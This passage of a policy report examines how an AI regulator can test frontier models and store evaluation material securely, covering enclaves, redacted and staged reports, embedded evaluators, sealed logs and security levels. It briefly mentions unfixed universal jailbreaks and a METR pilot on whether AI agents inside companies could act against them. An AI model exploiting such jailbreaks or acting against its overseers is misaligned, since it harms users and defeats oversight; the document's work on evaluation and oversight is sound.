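A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the person who runs the machine. It can also prove which program it is running. The provider would load the encrypted model, the office would load its test questions, and the enclave would release only the results both sides agreed on. The office could then test the model without seeing its weights, and the provider couldn't adapt the model to the questions because it would never see them.

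An attacker who found a flaw in the hardware might get both. The results could also reveal too much, for example if the two sides agreed to release complete answers about a pathogen. Enclaves are still awkward to use with the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them at scale. They also write that all parties have to be online at the same time.

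The testing platform that the Commission and ENISA plan to have ready by the end of 2026 could work this way. They have not said publicly whether providers would share control of it.

### Redacted and staged reports

A provider can also send the office a report with the most dangerous passages removed. This takes little effort, and anyone who steals the report gets less. The office can follow the provider's reasoning but can't check the evidence behind the missing passages.

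Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much a reader of a redacted report can miss. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have come away less worried, even though it wasn't false. If an office accepts redacted reports, its officials should therefore read the full text at least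 once in a reading room.

In staged reporting, a provider withholds the details of a weakness until it has fixed it. Suppose a provider discovers a universal jailbreak on Monday. That day it tells the office that a weakness exists, what kind of harm it allows and when to expect a repair. It also sends a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single letter. Once the jailbreak no longer works, the provider sends the report itself. The office computes the report's fingerprint and compares it with Monday's to check whether anyone has changed the text.

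A thief who copied the office's files on Wednesday would learn that a filter had a weakness, but not how to exploit it. In the earlier example of 12 reports a year and 30-day repairs, the thief had a 99 percent chance of finding an unfixed weakness. Staging would cut the chance of finding usable instructions in those reports to nearly zero, if the repairs worked.

The provider may be slow to fix the weakness, since nobody outside the company can judge how bad it is. A vague notice could also alarm a government into overreacting, as the United States may have done with Fable 5. Both problems would be smaller if officials could watch a demonstration on the provider's computers within a day or two, and if the provider had to hand over the full report after, say, 30 days, even if it hadn't fixed the weakness.

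### Officials inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

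Anthropic is already trying a voluntary version. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has given a METR team nearly the same access as its own employees. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

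METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic appeared in November. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

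According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published version to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

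Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside a company could act against it, while the November assessment dealt with the speed of research, where the evidence contains many trade secrets.

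According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for the November assessment. The terms the company had announced three weeks before publication sound narrower. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as saying that it can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. But those categories include information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

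Critics doubt that such an arrangement can restrain a company. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can withdraw its access, it has too few staff, and some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Government evaluators with a legal right of access would avoid the first problem but not the other two. An office could rotate its officials so that they don't get too close to one company, but they would then take their knowledge of that company's secrets into a rival's building.

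Two other bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations instead. An earlier version of FRONTIER had these verifiers report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Either plan would leave most of the sensitive material with the verifiers or evaluators rather than the government, and a small private firm might be easier to break into than a ministry.

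A 2025 Senate bill took the opposite approach and would have required developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That would have given officials almost everything they could want to test, but it would also have made their computers a very attractive target for attackers.

| Design | What leaves the provider | What the office can check | How it could still leak | Main cost |
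|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged interface | Answers to test questions | The model's behaviour | Stolen login, saved transcripts | Computing, testers' time |
| Provider's premises | Notes and conclusions | Behaviour, internal calculations, records | Notes, memory | Travel and skilled staff |
| Reading room | Notes | Full documents | Photographs, memory | Slow access |
| Joint secure environment | Encrypted model, agreed results | Behaviour, with the questions hidden from the provider | Hardware flaws, overly detailed results | Slow and complex computing |
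| Redacted report | Everything except the dangerous passages | Part of the provider's reasoning | Poor redaction | Missing evidence |
| Staged report | A short notice, then the full report | The weakness, after its repair | Failed repairs | Late scrutiny |
| Officials inside the company | Reports to the office | Most of what the company itself knows | Conversation, later jobs | Many staff |

### Sealing the logs

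In most of these designs, the provider can watch what the office does, which caused the dispute over logs in the EU's consultation. A third party, such as a national cybersecurity agency, could help settle that dispute by holding the key to the most revealing part of the log.

The provider's system would keep two records of each evaluation. The provider's security team could watch the open record live, and it would show when each account logged in, which systems it used and how much data it took. The second record would contain the questions and answers. The system would encrypt each entry immediately, and only the third party would have the key. Every hour, the system would send the third party a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted record, so that any later change could be detected.

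If an account began copying large amounts of data at night, the provider could block it and ask the third party to open the relevant entries. Otherwise the record would stay sealed until the evaluation ended. The office would then give the provider any jailbreaks it had found, so that engineers could start fixing them. The office shouldn't wait that long to report a severe jailbreak. It could finish its tests on that subject first and warn the provider within a few days.

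A thief would need both the sealed record and the key. As an invented example, if the provider had a 10 percent chance of losing the record and the third party an independent 5 percent chance of losing the key, the chance of losing both would be 0.5 percent. A more basic weakness is that the model has to read a question to answer it, so a dishonest provider could copy the question before the system sealed it. A secure enclave would make that much harder, but the evaluation would cost more.

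### Protecting what the office still holds

An office can't leave all sensitive material with providers, because it needs some records to do its job and its own testers produce new secrets. The right level of protection for this material depends on who would want to steal it.

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who look for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 should stop the operations those states give top priority.

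Level 3 would probably be enough for training details and release dates, which mostly interest rival companies. Unfixed jailbreaks, pathogen transcripts and descriptions of a provider's own security would interest states, so they need something closer to level 4. Only a copy of the weights would clearly require level 5. No AI office is publicly known to have set itself a level. In March 2026 an extortion group published data from the Commission's web hosting, so at least that part of the Commission's network fell short of level 3.

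RAND wrote its security levels for model weights, and some defences that suit a huge file do little to protect a small one. If an office limited outgoing traffic to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 116 days to copy one terabyte of weights, but only 20 seconds to copy a two-megabyte Model Report. Documents therefore need other kinds of protection.

Letting fewer people read the files is probably the most useful safeguard. If each reader has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking a file in a year, 40 readers give an 18 percent chance of at least one leak and 5 readers give about 2.5 percent. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a working system with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename, which protects against careless talk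 as well as spies.

Security clearances help identify people with debts, hidden loyalties or a record of dishonesty. But they can take months, which is a problem for an office that needs scarce specialists quickly. An office could require clearance only for access to dangerous transcripts and details of unfixed weaknesses, and let uncleared staff start work on the rest.

A separate network with no internet connection would have kept files safe from most of the intrusions at other regulators. But it would also be inconvenient, and officials would be tempted to copy a paragraph into an ordinary email. The OCC's losses came through ordinary email, so an office with a separate network should also use that network for messages and meeting notes about the files.

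Each file could be given a deletion date when it arrives, and an official would have to give a written reason to postpone it. The software would also have to delete the backups. The office could keep the file's fingerprint and a short summary in case it later needed to prove what the provider had told it.

Limits on officials joining a rival company protect the confidential information they remember. A one-year wait would cover most of the useful life of a training secret, but an office might have to pay people during that year, and some good candidates would refuse the job. A ban that applied only to officials who had read a competitor's most sensitive files would deter fewer candidates.

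The office could run inexpensive breach drills. It could pretend one night that someone had stolen a jailbreak report, then time how long staff took to find every copy and reach an engineer at the provider who could act. A sensible target for a working jailbreak would be a few hours, compared with the 146 days CISA took to notify chemical plants.

All these measures need staff, and little is public about AI offices' capacity. The EU AI Office had 40 people working on safety before its enforcement powers began. If it placed six officials in each of six companies, as METR has done at Anthropic, it would have four left for everything else. Shorter visits would be more realistic. An assessment as large as METR's in November takes about 27 weeks of one person's work, so ten officials who each work 44 weeks a year could do about 16 a year. Offices have published even less about their secure rooms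 and networks, so outsiders can't tell which of these designs they could run today.

### Does an office that holds less have to trust the provider more?

If the office does all its checks on the provider's computers, a dishonest provider could show it a more cautious model than the one customers use, leave out bad test results or delete an old record. An office with its own copies of the model and records would be harder to fool.

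Most files in an office's archive contain the provider's own account. A Model Report describes tests that the company ran and chose to report, and storing it in Brussels doesn't make it more accurate. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that inspection can reveal more than paperwork does. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR disagreed with the company about whether its models might have crossed a threshold, although Anthropic still controlled the evidence.

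An office can also make cheating harder without holding the material. To guard against a provider giving customers a different model from the one tested, officials could get a fingerprint of the tested weights from the provider, then make unannounced visits to check that its customer-facing servers run a file with the same fingerprint. They would have to repeat both steps after each update.

Missing results are harder to find, but the office can improve its chances by choosing which transcripts it reads. Suppose a provider has 200 test transcripts, and 10 of them contradict its report. If the provider picks the sample, the office may see none of the 10. If officials pick 20 at random in a reading room, they have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one, and if they pick 40, the chance is 90 percent. The provider must commit to a complete list of its tests before it knows which ones the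 officials will choose, because otherwise it could leave the contradictory ones off.

None of this helps much if nobody knows how to run the right test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal rules for relying on methods that don't yet exist for evaluating severe risks. Until those methods exist, an office with a full copy of a model might not learn much more than one with a good interface.

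The objection is stronger when the office needs to preserve evidence or respond to an emergency. A fining case can take years, and a provider under investigation has a reason to get rid of records. The office could keep an encrypted copy and leave the key with a court, so that a thief couldn't read the file and the provider couldn't change it. In an emergency, officials don't have time to go to a court or fly to California. They need to know beforehand what the model can do, who uses it and whom to call at the company. Most of that information would be of little use to an attacker.

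An office also depends on providers to report incidents. The EU AI Office, for example, had no formal report on the RubyGems episode, which outside researchers revealed about four months after it happened. Better storage wouldn't have helped, and officials can't ask to read a file they don't know exists. An evaluator working inside the company, or an employee using the office's whistleblower tool, might have told them months earlier.
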